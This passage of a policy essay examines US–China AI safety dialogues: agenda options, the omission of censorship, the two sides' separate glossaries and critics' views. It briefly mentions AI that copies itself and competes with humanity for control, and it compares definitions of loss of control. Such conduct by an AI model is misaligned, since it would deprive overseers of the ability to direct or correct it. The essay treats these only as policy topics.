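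A technical agenda does not keep political content out either. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the two sides to compare testing protocols and ways of making models do "what their users intend". An American official who asks for China's testing protocols may receive the content standard with its 31 risks. That standard sometimes requires a model to refuse what its user intends. The delegations might also include the people who enforce the standard. The Asia Society notes that Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the Cyberspace Administration, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

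### Announcing what was left out

The scientists could keep their agenda and add a short note to each statement. A cautious version might read: "We did not discuss how governments regulate political content, and nothing here endorses or criticises their rules." A bolder version would describe how the participants' countries differ in regulating it. No IDAIS organiser appears to have proposed either version in public.

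The best precedent is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the US and Chinese governments set out their opposing views on Vietnam, Korea and Taiwan in separate passages, so neither had to pretend that the other had changed its mind. They also acknowledged "essential differences" between their social systems, and then listed what they agreed on.

Unofficial dialogues offer weaker precedents. Siddiqui and colleagues disclosed that they had set aside topics people would consider too sensitive, but they did so in a research report, not a joint statement. In a Brookings transcript (2025), Colin Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, described its task as finding both "consensus and dissents" on the limits of AI in national security. The two teams have published some of their differences as definitions of terms, not as a list of subjects they had agreed to avoid.

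Even the cautious note would make it hard for a Chinese company that had passed the content tests to cite an IDAIS statement as support for those tests. Western readers would also learn from it that "safety" in the statement covered only part of what Chinese regulators mean by the word. The note would not have prevented the misreading that Colville criticised, because that concerned a pledge by companies.

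The note could be difficult to draft, because participants would have to agree on how to describe the subject they were leaving out. A Chinese scientist could hardly sign a sentence that used the word "censorship". "Regulation of online content" would be safer, but some Western signatories might find it too polite. Hostile readers could also treat the note as an admission that the organisers had known about the problem and given in.

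### Definitions first

Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found early on that the lack of shared definitions made it hard to understand each other precisely. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published before the Geneva talks of 2024, the American organisers wrote that the teams had compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than look for a "lowest common denominator" that both could accept. The teams began with six terms at a meeting in Munich in February 2024.

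Each team then wrote its own glossary. Brookings published the American one, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024, nearly five years after the dialogue began. At another Munich meeting in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The Americans added one more term in January 2026.

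Three of the terms show what a reader can learn by comparing the two sides.

| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | People are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. | A system does not operate according to the objectives people intended, *or* people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. |
| Transparency | How much information about an AI system is available to individuals | People can understand and explain how a system works, but transparency must not harm national interests. |
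| Trustworthy AI | AI that aligns with society's core values and minimises harm | AI that benefits humanity, on condition that it ensures "social security" and respects people's rights |

The Chinese definitions of transparency and trustworthy AI are in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). "Social security" there means the security of society, not pensions.

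The word "or" makes the Chinese definition of loss of control much wider than the American one. Suppose a Chinese chatbot gives an accurate history of Taiwan's elections against its developer's wishes, but the developer can switch it off at any time. This is not loss of control in the American sense, but the Chinese definition, read literally, covers it because the system did not do what its developer intended. That definition would also cover many ordinary software faults.

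Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li was clearly concerned with graver risks than political content, including AI that copies itself and competes with humanity for control, but the remedies Li listed include guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". In China, compliance includes meeting the content standard, so the entry reaches content control within a few paragraphs, even though the IDAIS scientists treat the term it defines as purely technical.

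Neither team defined *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security". The American glossary has no entry for either English word, and Li used *anquan* repeatedly without defining it. The English version uses "safety" where the word describes guardrails and "security" where it describes peace between regions. Both translations are reasonable, but an English reader cannot tell that they stand for one Chinese word. Using the method they already have, each team could add an entry that quotes its government's definition and marks which of several cases it covers: a model that helps make nerve gas, one that copies itself, one that leaks private data, and one that criticises the ruling party.

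Definitions can also create new confusion. The American experts defined catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. In the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so an engineered virus that killed ten million Americans would fall well short of the population threshold, though anyone at an IDAIS meeting would call it a catastrophe. The purpose of the glossaries is also easy to misunderstand, and China Daily described a "shared glossary" when the teams had deliberately written separate ones. In the same article, Dong Ting, the Tsinghua fellow who has written about disinformation, described the purpose more accurately as understanding "why we define things differently".

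### Other meetings for contested subjects

Negotiators already use separate channels for some disputes. Kimmel, the former American diplomat, would leave export controls to the economic talks, where officials discuss them anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander would also leave plans for global institutions, including China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, to a separate channel. Neither proposal includes a meeting on censorship, which Kimmel thought Washington should respond to by developing countermeasures at home and spreading American AI technology abroad.

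Forged political media is the contested subject most likely to suit a separate meeting. Before the Geneva talks, the American organisers of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue urged the two governments to discuss deepfakes that interfere in elections or undermine confidence in leaders. They wanted officials to consider how to trace such videos, how to label AI output, and what limits states should observe in their own information operations. Those limits are highly political, but they concern what one state does to another rather than what a government lets its citizens read. In its account of unofficial dialogues on military AI, Tsinghua CISS also listed disinformation and deepfakes as things that could worsen international tensions.

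Human rights would be much harder. The European Union has held a separate human rights dialogue with China since 1995. The dialogue reached its fortieth round in 2025, while trade continued. Human rights organisations have often asked the EU to suspend it because it has achieved so little. The United States last held its equivalent dialogue in 2015. A separate meeting can therefore protect the main talks, but officials can also use it to avoid dealing with the subject.

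With separate meetings, scientists don't have to attend both. A Chinese virologist could work on DNA screening while lawyers, writers and exiles discussed information control elsewhere. One person can support both kinds of work, as Mary Robinson does. She signed the narrow Venice statement and is a member of The Elders, who want a wider definition of AI safety. But supporting both is easier for her, as a former president of Ireland, than it would be for a professor in Beijing.

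### A wide agenda, or no deal with Beijing

Some Chinese experts also want a wide agenda, but with different topics. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed that the two countries discuss unemployment, retraining, climate forecasting, open-source technology for poorer countries, and how people can preserve a sense of value as machines become more autonomous. Sun thought talking about ethics could build trust. Sun's list is far broader than IDAIS's but does not include censorship.

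American critics are more concerned about what China gains from talking. Kimmel, who disagrees with them, summarised their argument fairly. The Chinese government has little reason to give anything up, and long negotiations delay changes it does not want. Talks also help it look like a responsible power. Its past promises have been hard to enforce. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, but neither government trusted the other to judge intent. An example from 2023 is directly relevant to the new channel for AI incidents. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary used the military crisis line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.

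Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He still recommended a narrow dialogue, which the United States would combine with as much pressure as possible through export controls to change Beijing's calculations.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", focuses on the danger of a bad agreement. Naval treaties between the world wars could limit fleets by tonnage, but AI has no comparable unit for inspectors to count. The think tank also objected to who was negotiating. China had sent diplomats instead of engineers to the earlier talks, and the US Treasury, which was to lead the American side, had "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

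These arguments are strongest against treaties. Scientists at an IDAIS meeting have no export controls to trade away, and their statements bind nobody. But the charge of lending respectability to a system of censorship does apply to them. Colville came closest to making this charge in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), which describes key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety as "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". If Western scientists praise a Chinese institution's commitment to "AI safety", their praise may be taken to cover its work on political content too. Yet Colville also supported dialogue on catastrophic risks.

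Few of these writers therefore advocate refusing to talk at all, although Semafor reported in May that some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire. Former officials told Chow that talks give Washington some insight into Chinese AI. Refusing to talk would give that up, and it would not remove any questions from China's content tests.

Combining talks with pressure, as McGuire recommended, carries its own risk. A Tsinghua CISS article criticized Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and warned that retaliation by both sides could undermine the dialogue. One of its examples came from the Chinese side, where Alibaba had banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a national database reported a security flaw in it.

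### How the choices compare

No organiser has tried these approaches side by side, so the ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Approach | Chance of agreement | Risk of misunderstanding | Cost to Chinese participants who speak freely | Effect on critics' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller technical exchange | High, since nobody has to sign a joint text | Medium; "testing" can still include political content | Low | Reassures those who fear concessions, but not those who object to censorship |
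| Present agenda with a note on what it omits | High for a neutral note, lower for a list of differences | Low | Low for a neutral note, higher for a list | Probably good, though some would call it an admission |
| Definitions first | High, because each side writes its own, but slow | Low for defined terms, unchanged for *anquan* | Low while experts quote official texts | Slightly good |
| Separate meetings | High in the technical meeting, low in the political one | Medium; readers may see only one set of results | High in the political meeting | Good only if the political meeting is serious |
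| Wide agenda including censorship | Low | Low if the text is frank, high if it is vague | High | Good if the text is frank, bad if it is vague |
| No dialogue | None | High | None, but they lose the chance to speak | Satisfies the firmest opponents |

The risk to Chinese participants limits the choice of agenda more than anything else. An American who criticises export controls at a meeting in Venice can repeat the criticism in a newspaper at home, while a Chinese scientist who criticises censorship may put their career at risk. A wide agenda might therefore make the conversation less honest, with the Chinese participants reciting their government's position or saying nothing.

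Chinese experts' publications have to be read with the same limits in mind. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian wanted to focus on frontier risks, testing and incidents, Sun preferred the wide social agenda, and Dong wanted practical steps against disinformation. None of them suggested discussing censorship. Their centre does research for the Chinese foreign ministry, among others, so the essays may reflect what is acceptable to propose as much as what the writers prefer.

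Dong has also questioned whether catastrophic risk is a politically neutral topic. In a 2025 article published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong argued that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes Silicon Valley's companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. China's preferred slogan, that AI safety is a "global public good", supports its own argument against letting a few countries control the rules. The IDAIS scientists used nearly the same words in the title of their Venice statement.

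Besides political content, the scientists have left out American chip controls and China's access to advanced models. A note about omissions could list all three. Chinese participants might accept that more readily than a note that mentioned only the subject their own government finds sensitive.
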